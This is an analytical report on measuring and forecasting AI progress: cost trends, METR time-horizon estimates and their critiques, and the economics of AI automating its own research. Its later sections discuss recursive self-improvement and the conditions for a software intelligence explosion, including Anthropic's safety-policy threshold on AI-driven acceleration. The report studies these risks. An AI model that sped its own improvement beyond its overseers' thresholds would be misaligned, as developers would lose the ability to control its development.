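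Part of the decline came from competition between sellers. To remove this effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so no seller can charge much more than the cost of the chips. They then adjusted for the fall in hardware prices and attributed the remaining decline, about threefold a year, to better algorithms. If open-weight developers were also catching up with closed rivals, this figure may overstate progress across the field.

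Over the same months, the cost of running the newest and best models on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. In one extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning.

Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much of the rise in scores was associated with this extra spending. They first related scores to the date alone, then to both the date and the price of running the benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, adding the price cut the effect of the date by about half, so roughly half of the measured progress was associated with paying more per answer. Adding the price made much less difference for competition mathematics and for SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, perhaps because reinforcement learning improved those skills without directly raising the cost of an answer.

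The regression doesn't prove that higher spending caused half of the gain, since expensive models may also have had better training. But Gundlach and colleagues got broadly similar results when they looked only at models below a maximum price. Anyone who extrapolates the trend in record scores is therefore also assuming, at least for some benchmarks, that users will keep paying more for each answer.

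### Computers and researchers

Chips don't design training methods, so Douglas and Verstyuk asked how much of AI's progress came from researchers. They used a standard economic formula in which output depends on computing power K and the number of researchers L:

output = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

The exponents are based on how research organisations spend their money and were not chosen to fit the history of AI. In a competitive market, firms should pay for staff and equipment in proportion to what each contributes, and research organisations in the United States spend about 80 per cent of the value they add on staff.

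According to this formula, doubling the number of researchers raises output by 74 per cent, while doubling computing power raises it by only 15 per cent. But computing power has doubled about every two years, which amounts to a 32-fold increase over a decade. Since 32^0.2 is 2, better computers alone would double output every ten years, which is about how fast the numbers of AI papers and patents grew.

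The model accounts for 88 per cent of the variation in the number of papers and 93 per cent for patents. Almost any two quantities that grow steadily will correlate, so these high figures give the model only limited support. The model accounts for only 66 to 79 per cent of the variation in measures of performance, such as chess ratings and image recognition. A combined index of machine-learning benchmarks doubled every two and a half to three years, much faster than the number of papers did.

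Douglas and Verstyuk suspect that they underestimated the computing power used for AI because they assumed that AI's share of all computing stayed constant. That share probably grew a great deal, since Nvidia's revenue rose from 3 per cent of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 per cent in 2022.

The exponent of 0.2 for compute may also be too low for today's leading companies. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, while Tadepalli cites an estimate that OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year. If compute's share of costs is rising across the industry, Douglas and Verstyuk's method would now give compute a larger exponent.

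### How AI differs from other technologies

Like chip makers, AI developers have needed ever more input for steady progress, in both compute and staff.

But AI's inputs have grown much faster. Cumulative production of solar modules, a fast-growing product, rose by about 37 per cent a year, while training compute rose fivefold a year. Even a modest exponent produces rapid improvement when the input grows that quickly.

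Software also spreads improvements in an unusual way. Wartime shipyards cut their costs at different rates, but every copy of a trained model has the same abilities, and a developer can make copies almost for free. Learning to make more copies therefore doesn't drive progress in AI the way it does in a factory. Each copy needs chips to run on, so the number in use depends on computing capacity and on how efficiently each one produces answers.

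Long hindcasts like those for solar panels are difficult in AI because the performance measures keep changing. A watt of solar capacity meant the same in 1980 as in 2010, but researchers can no longer compare models on MNIST, a test of recognising handwritten digits, because models now get perfect scores. Douglas and Verstyuk's combined index deals with this by adding new tasks as they appear, 8,858 in all, so its growth partly reflects how many benchmarks researchers create.

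AI also depends on rising budgets more than most technologies do. The table divides the growth in effective training compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) into three sources. It uses the fivefold growth in training compute, the 49 per cent rise in chip performance per dollar and the 2.7-fold gain in efficiency from the 2024 estimate. These figures cover different periods, so the shares are rough.

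| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of total growth (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on each training run | 3.4-fold | 47% |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.5-fold | 15% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.7-fold | 38% |
| All three together | 13-fold | 100% |

Using Ho and colleagues' sixfold estimate would raise algorithms' share of the growth in effective compute to just over half, while counting only the gains that don't depend on scale would lower it to about 5 per cent. If spending per run stopped growing, effective compute would grow about fourfold a year instead of thirteenfold, and probably less, because some gains from better algorithms appear only when developers train larger models.

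## How far ahead can measured AI trends be extended?

Forecasts of AI capability usually extend a trend in test results rather than in compute or spending. The best-known series is METR's time horizon. It is the length of task that an AI completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In March 2025 METR reported that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The estimate has changed a great deal since then, partly because AI improved faster and partly because METR changed the test.

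### Shorter doubling times

In January, METR (2026) released a revised test, Time Horizon 1.1. It has 228 tasks, up from 170, and 31 of them would take a person at least eight hours, up from 14. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added even longer tasks and reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

| Tasks | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
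|---|---|---|---|
| Original | since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Original | since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Original | since 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 | recent models | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The speed-up also appears in the original set of tasks, so the new tasks alone don't explain it. But changing the tasks did make the trend steeper, even though the models were the same. On Time Horizon 1.1, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while the estimate for the later GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent.

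*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) measured this effect by comparing seven AI systems with results on both versions. A doubling on the original scale corresponded to about a 2.3-fold rise on the new one. With only seven systems, the 95 per cent interval runs from just over 2-fold to 2.6-fold.

Joining horizons from different versions of the test into one series is therefore risky. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that in May 2026 METR measured Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at roughly 16 hours, the edge of what the test could measure. By November, the best public models reached up to 27 hours on the new tasks. Comparing these two figures directly would suggest that the horizon now doubles every eight or nine months, but METR's estimate of the doubling time from a consistent set of tasks is less than half that.

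### A second measure of acceleration

The Epoch Capabilities Index also shows rapid growth. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on OpenAI's research, cites Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to a doubling of the time horizon at 80 per cent success. By that rule, 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months and 16.4 points means one every 3.7 months, close to METR's figure. Because the rule comes from models that METR had tested, the two measures are not independent, and their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

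Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code. The researchers ran hindcasts with eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, refitting each curve whenever they added an observation.

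Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. The best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, perhaps because developers have not trained models to work with only five attempts and no external tools, as it requires. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models appeared.

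The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. Progress in other areas may have been slower. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI now contributes to its own development, which may be one cause of the more recent speed-up.

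Epoch AI's test is good evidence against forecasting with a single straight line from 2023, but it is much less useful for choosing a replacement. Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the two lines, and the researchers compared them mainly on forecasts up to six months ahead, and never beyond twelve.

### An S-curve with its midpoint in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the same data supported a slowdown equally well. They fitted a logistic curve to the original time horizons of 15 record-setting models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, which would mean the fastest growth was already over.

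Their curve implies a ceiling, which we can estimate because a logistic reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. On the original tasks, METR put OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, at 94 minutes and xAI's Grok 4, released in July, at 109 minutes. That suggests a value of about 100 minutes at the curve's inflection point in early June, and therefore a ceiling of about 200 minutes.

METR had already measured a model above that ceiling before the paper appeared. In December 2025 it put Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes on the original tasks, but the interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes did not rule the ceiling out. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Even the bottom of that interval is well above the ceiling, so this result does rule it out. Mythos Preview,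 at 16 hours, was nearly five times the ceiling. These later figures come from Time Horizon 1.1, which uses a different set of tasks and gives recent models somewhat longer horizons, but that effect is far too small to account for the gap.

Ge and colleagues' measure of fit helps to explain the error. Their logistic had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but they calculated these errors from horizons in minutes. A 10 per cent error on a 173-minute horizon adds about 300 to the sum of squared errors, while a tenfold error on GPT-2's two-second horizon adds less than 0.1, so the latest few models determine almost the whole result. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which gives equal weight to equal percentage errors. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two scores are not directly comparable.

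METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* objects more generally that, when growth has not yet slowed, tiny changes in the data can give a fitted logistic curve a very different ceiling. For the same reason, the lack of a visible slowdown does not show that the ceiling is far away.

Ge and colleagues also have a theory of why growth might look exponential and then stop. They treat a model's capability as its base ability, which comes from scale and data, multiplied by a boost from reasoning. Each factor follows its own S-curve. They prove that a product of several such curves, with evenly spaced inflection points, grows exponentially at first, then at a declining rate as one factor after another levels off, and stops growing soon after the last one does.

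Fitting this version to the data puts the inflection point for base ability in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. If that were right, growth should have been slowing noticeably by the autumn of 2026, because a logistic curve's percentage growth rate has already fallen by half at the inflection point. METR's November estimate shows no such slowdown.

Ge and colleagues got the dates wrong, but their theory identifies a real weakness in the trend. Epoch AI's result suggests that much of the growth since 2024 came with a new kind of training, for reasoning, and nobody who extended the trend in 2023 could have known that it would arrive in time to continue it. A forecast that extends today's trend for five years assumes that reasoning will keep improving for that long or that something else will take over when it stops. Kurzweil's cascade of S-curves requires the same assumption.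 Ge and colleagues say they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, and that continued exponential growth remains plausible.

### What a doubling is worth

METR's method assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Instead of a straight line, they fitted one curve for all the systems, relating the time a task takes humans to its difficulty for AI. The curve could rise at any rate but never fall. It predicted success on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's method did.

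Task difficulty rose almost in proportion to the logarithm of the time humans need, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. An AI that can do 3-minute tasks can therefore nearly do 30-minute ones. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is also a tenfold increase, but it requires a much larger gain in ability.

METR's revised figures give a time horizon of about 5 minutes for GPT-4o (May 2024) and about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025). Most of that twelvefold rise took place in the flat stretch, where longer tasks are not much harder, so a modest improvement in ability could have produced it. The 89-day doubling time includes this period and probably exaggerates how quickly the models' ability grew. But the flat stretch cannot explain the later rise from one hour to about 16 in some fourteen months, a doubling every three and a half months, because each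 doubling in that range does make the tasks harder.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that this problem affects every measure of AI. We can't say that capability is growing exponentially, or that one model was a bigger step than another, without a scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, and no such scale exists. A forecast that the horizon will reach 100 hours by some date avoids part of this problem because it concerns only hours. But it still assumes that the relationship between hours and difficulty stays regular for tasks much longer than any in the test, and the kink between 2 and 30 minutes shows that this relationship can change.

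The human times are also uncertain. METR usually averages the times of people who completed a task, but for some tasks it has only an expert's estimate. It had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

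The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of this analysis. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope would change if the error varied with task length. For example, METR may have used more skilled people for harder tasks. These people would have finished faster than typical professionals, so METR would have underestimated the length of the longest tasks and therefore the rate of growth. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

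### Dependence on one programme

Costa tried to forecast AI milestones from public records and concluded that the records could not support a forecast. Of the 62 AI systems in his audit, which covers evidence up to August 2026, only seven have both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Developers of closed models mostly don't publish their compute, and none of the 35 open-weight models has a METR measurement.

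Outsiders therefore have very little data to test whether compute predicts the time horizon, let alone to separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms.

METR also produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, or 73 per cent. These results share tasks and methods, so a flaw in METR's test could affect all of them. The sample is not a complete list of models, and Costa deliberately included METR's horizons, which must raise their share. But without a second long-running programme, nobody can tell how much of the trend is specific to METR's tasks.

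### From test tasks to real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and most can be scored automatically. The time scale is based on how long skilled people take, but these people know as little about the project as a new employee would. Someone familiar with the work could often finish much sooner. METR therefore warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do a professional's ordinary day of work. AI agents also did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

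Other evidence supports these warnings. A March 2026 study listed in METR's *Notes* found that software project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models in November to design new AI evaluations, a task that depends on judgement, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

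The best data on real work come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours.

This is rapid progress, but the success rate is far below what the benchmark suggests. A model with a 27-hour horizon and a typical slope should complete nearly 90 per cent of three-hour tasks. Success also varied widely by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 35 per cent for launching them and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly complete work can contain mistakes that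 take people considerable effort to correct.

The trend in these figures is also uncertain, because researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. The figures understate progress if researchers assigned harder work as the agents improved, but overstate it if they learned to pick tasks that agents do well.

Naam uses these data to argue that the famous charts are misleading. He calculates that agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools. Estimates based on the ECI and METR's benchmark were roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which is 33 and 41 times as long.

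A constant gap between the benchmark and real work would delay the forecast progress without changing its growth rate. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months each, real work would lag the benchmark by a year and a half. More importantly, Naam argues that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies.

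OpenAI's published percentages allow a rough check. One can assume that the typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric mean of each range's endpoints) and draw a logistic curve through the two success rates for each month.

| Success rate | Horizon in March 2026 | Horizon in October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
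| 80 per cent | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Each curve has only two points, and the 80 per cent values lie far outside the range of the data, so these numbers are very approximate. They suggest that Naam is right about high reliability, but that the horizon at 50 per cent has been growing almost as fast as METR's. The curves differ because the success rate depended less on task length in October than in March. This would make sense if agents now fail mainly at particular kinds of work, such as code for running models, regardless of length. An employer who needs reliable results should therefore expect much slower progress than the usual chart shows, at least until developers fix those weaknesses.

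METR has found similar exponential trends in several other fields, though the time horizons differ widely. That is some reason to expect growth outside software too. But seven months of data from one company, OpenAI, can't establish a long-run growth rate for real work.

### How quickly the range widens

Reasonable forecasts can diverge within a year. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 5.3 hours on Time Horizon 1.1. Extending the trend from there for a year gives 19 hours using the doubling time since 2019, 37 hours using the one since 2023, and 93 hours using the one since 2024. The November 2026 figure was up to 27 hours, although on different tasks.

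A METR researcher's forecasts show how tempting it is to follow the latest data. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports that the researcher's January predictions for the year already seemed much too conservative by February, after Opus 4.6 appeared. The researcher no longer thought it plausible that AI agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks by the end of the year. On METR's new tasks in November, agents still failed half the time at a task length of about 27 hours.

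Farmer and Lafond's formula for forecast error, K²(t + t²/m), gives a sense of how uncertainty grows over longer periods. They tested it on costs, so applying it to time horizons is only an illustration. Taking the best measured horizon at the end of each March gives this series:

- 2019 and 2020: 2 seconds
- 2021: 9 seconds
- 2022: 36 seconds
- 2023: 3.5 minutes
- 2024: 3.6 minutes
- 2025: 1 hour
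- 2026: 12 hours

The first four values come from METR's original tasks and the rest from Time Horizon 1.1. The seven yearly changes in the natural logarithm average 1.43, a doubling every 5.8 months, and their standard deviation, K, is about 1.1. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, the formula gives the ranges below, which extend one standard deviation either side of the median. Here a week is 40 hours and a year is 2,000 hours.

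| Years ahead | Low | Median | High | Factor either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 week | 3 weeks | 9 weeks | 3.2 |
| 3 | 5 weeks | 1 year | 9 years | 10 |
| 5 | 8 months | 17 years | 410 years | 24 |

Even if the formula were right, about a third of outcomes would fall outside these ranges. The one-year range is wide, but a company could use it to prepare for AI that can handle projects of one to nine weeks. The five-year range is too wide to guide most decisions.

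K may be too high, because it partly reflects when companies released models. The record barely changed between March 2023 and March 2024, then rose 17-fold in a year. With a K of 0.5, the five-year range would be 4 to 73 years. However, if shocks carry over from year to year as much as Farmer and Lafond found for costs, the original five-year factor rises from 24 to about 60, which widens the range.

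The formula also assumes a constant underlying growth rate, but Epoch AI's results suggest that the rate changed in 2024. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 7 weeks after one year, 14 years after three and about 1,400 years after five. The first value is within the range in the table, but the other two are above it. A forecast of three years or more therefore depends heavily on whether the recent or the long-run growth rate continues, and the record contains only one clear change of pace to judge from.

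Checking such forecasts will also become harder. METR counts only tasks that people can't simply divide into independent parts, so a thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as one thousand-hour task. Timing people on even a one-year task would take a year, and nobody can time several people on a 17-year task.

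## What changes when AI does the research that improves AI?

If the growth rate of AI capability changes, the most likely cause is AI taking over some of the research. Unlike a solar panel, a better AI model can help write the code, run the experiments and choose the methods that produce its successor. Economists have adapted an older model of research to work out when this help would cause progress to keep accelerating.

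### Researchers and the stock of ideas

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones, whose later model treats ideas as recipes, proposed that the flow of new ideas depends on the number of researchers and on the ideas they already have. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply his model to AI by letting algorithmic efficiency, A, stand for the stock of ideas:

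yearly gain in A = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here L is the number of researchers. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

Suppose λ and β are both 1, so the yearly gain depends only on the number of researchers. A team that adds 10 units a year to a stock of 100 grows it by 10 per cent. When the stock reaches 200, the same 10 units add only 5 per cent, and the team has to double in size to restore 10 per cent growth. Bloom and colleagues found this pattern of rising effort in semiconductors.

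With a fixed number of researchers, growth speeds up only if the elasticity of the yearly gain with respect to A exceeds 1, meaning that a 1 per cent rise in A increases the gain by more than 1 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues report that this elasticity is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and that studies of software and AI algorithms have not found it above 1.

### Adding AI to the research staff

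In the extended model, AI capability, C, depends on algorithmic efficiency and training compute, and it also raises the yearly gain in efficiency. Better algorithms therefore produce more capable AI, which finds still better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of its two elasticities. Progress in A accelerates by itself if

(elasticity of the gain to A) + (elasticity of the gain to C) × (elasticity of C to A) > 1

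Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration, because growth keeps speeding up even when human labour and computing power stay fixed.

Suppose the elasticity of the gain with respect to A is 0.4 and the elasticity of C with respect to A is 0.8. If the elasticity of the gain with respect to C is 0.5, the total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.8, and progress slows. If that elasticity is 1, the total is 0.4 + 1 × 0.8, or 1.2, and progress accelerates. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1 − total) times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling takes six months.

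| Doubling of efficiency | Total elasticity of 0.8 | Total elasticity of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| 2nd | 6.9 months | 5.2 months |
| 3rd | 7.9 months | 4.5 months |
| 4th | 9.1 months | 4.0 months |
| 10th | 20.9 months | 1.7 months |

In the accelerating case, efficiency would become infinite after about 46 months, so something outside the model would have to stop the growth before then. In the other case, AI contributes to research throughout, but ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines, but in this model it follows only if AI's research ability improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

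The elasticities can also change, which would make an acceleration temporary. If training requires two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them, overall efficiency would only double even if AI reduced that process's compute to zero. Some methods also have limits. If the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip already reach half the chip's maximum speed, they can become at most twice as fast.

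### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation with existing data. They combined people, AI systems and experiments into a single measure of research effort and rewrote the condition as a product of three terms:

- The return to research is growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by growth in research effort. They put both at about threefold a year, so the return is 1.
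- An increase in algorithmic efficiency by a factor of e (about 2.7) adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), if better algorithms help as much as extra compute does.
- The last term is how much one more ECI point raises research effort. It is the hardest to measure.

The product exceeds 1 if the last term is more than 1/6.5. Acceleration therefore sustains itself if each ECI point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive.

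To estimate the actual value, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity at the time of the earlier model. More recently, Anthropic staff using Claude Mythos Preview estimated that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound gain of 9 per cent per point, well below 15 per cent.

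The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that AI is very unlikely to help as much as having every technical employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. In METR's (2026) survey of technical workers, the median respondent reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier evidence that people overestimate such gains. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only 4 per cent per point.

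Code output is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated that the increase still implies researchers were more than twice as productive, provided the code was as good and concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

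Other errors could make the loop look weaker than it is. The 9 per cent is an average since early 2025, and the effect of each ECI point has probably grown. Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model in autumn 2026 said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* These figures come from interviews and informal polls and are too rough to take literally, but if they were accurate, the doubling would exceed the threshold if the newer model was less than about 4.5 ECI points better.

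The threshold is also uncertain, because the return to research depends on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues used a rate of threefold a year but also list an estimate of tenfold. At the tenfold rate, with the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the estimated 9 per cent. The calculation is therefore more useful for identifying what to measure than for deciding whether the acceleration has begun.

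### METR's study inside Anthropic

METR studied a different question with much better data. It looked at how much faster Anthropic was already progressing. Between August and October 2026, METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal records and interviewed about 15 employees. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and internal surveys.

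Their best public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI, on which the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also quotes METR's overall judgement, which draws on the unpublished evidence too. METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

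*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current speed-up in AI progress to AI itself. If progress is now twice as fast as before, this estimate implies that it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez describes other parts of the argument: the speed-up began around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours, and it has lasted too long to be explained by a burst of hiring or a single breakthrough. METR thinks that causes other than AI were probably important in late 2025.

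Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence it found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. The 80 per cent figure is best treated as the opinion of well-informed experts.

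The benchmark result is easier to challenge. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, which may mean that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. The philosopher Toby Ord also gets 1.4, by treating Mythos as a one-off jump from an unusually large training run. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had raised a similar possibility about Mythos Preview, and suggested that later models might return to a slower pace.

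In reply, Rodriguez cites the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who points out that the scores were the main evidence METR could publish, not the main reason for its conclusion. Rodriguez also cites the economist Karthik Tadepalli, who used public data to check the comparison with other companies. He expected to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced. It seems safe to conclude that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks sped up and that AI contributed. It is much less certain whether the factor is nearer 1.4 or 2.

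The exact factor matters to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI. In August 2026 the company reported a less than twofold increase, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

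### How progress can double without running away

METR's result, a large speed-up from AI, is compatible with the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, which describes a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself. Even a weak loop amplifies progress that comes from elsewhere.

Suppose more staff and compute raise an AI system's capability by one ECI point. If each point makes research 9 per cent more productive, this eventually adds another 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.59 points. Those 0.59 points make research more productive again and add 0.34 more, then 0.20, and so on. The total approaches 1/(1 − 0.585), or about 2.4 points.

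If staff and compute keep growing at their old rates, this loop would eventually make progress 2.4 times as fast as it would be without AI's help, and the pace would then hold steady. A loop with a strength of 0.5 would make progress twice as fast. If staff and compute stopped growing, the loop would have no growth to amplify, and progress would slow down. With a strength of 1 or more, each round would add at least as much as the one before, so the total would have no limit.

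METR's finding that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up is compatible with this, because the loop can amplify even steady growth in compute. So a doubling could be the result of a weak loop or the early stage of a strong one. To tell which, researchers would need to see whether the pace keeps rising without faster growth in staff and compute, and one year of data from one company is not enough to show that.

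Some of the most alarming forecasts assume that the acceleration will compound. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this study, writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if it does. If two years of progress now take one year, the next two will take six months, and the two after that three months, only if the feedback loop is already strong enough or soon will be. METR did not find a bottleneck likely to prevent further progress in the next 12 months, although its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study and it is not confident in the current one.

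### The case for a software-only explosion

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, argues that better software might be enough to cause an intelligence explosion. The usual objection is that an explosion would need better chips, and chip factories take years to build. Forethought considers what would happen if AI systems could do every task in AI research and the amount of hardware then stayed fixed.

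Training a frontier model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. In 2025, the computers that trained such a model could probably have run hundreds of thousands of copies. A company that automated research would therefore gain a very large number of AI researchers almost at once, though perhaps fewer than hundreds of thousands if each copy needed a long time to think. Forethought's rough guess is that software efficiency, which had been doubling about every six months, might then double every month or two.

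Whether AI progress speeds up depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort so far doubles. With fixed hardware, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. If r is above 1, the next doubling of efficiency needs less than twice as much work as the last, so twice as many researchers finish it sooner. If r is below 1, it needs more than twice as much work and takes longer.

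Suppose software efficiency takes a month to double the first time. With an r of 3, each later doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the one before, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite in less than three months. With an r of 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the one before, but software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in the first ten months. Forethought thinks this is very roughly as fast as the best AI systems were improving in 2025, when more and better hardware also contributed.

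Forethought thinks r is probably above 1. Its main evidence is Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates in other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logical problems.

These estimates may be too high if hardware is fixed. They compare software progress with the number of human researchers, but those researchers also had better computers every year. If faster computers produced some of the progress, adding researchers alone would achieve less than r implies. The image recognition estimate also measures how efficiently a model can be trained, while the number of AIs that can do research depends on how efficiently they run.

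### Compute for experiments

AI researchers spend much of their time testing ideas, which takes compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, while experiments and other training used the rest. A million automated researchers with the same number of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

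How serious this is depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who helped write the paper, had earlier tried to find out from how AI companies responded to changes in the relative price of researchers and compute, but their results were inconclusive. Forethought replies that more efficient algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments and training runs need, so a fixed number of chips could run more of them over time. This helps only if small experiments are a good guide to large models.

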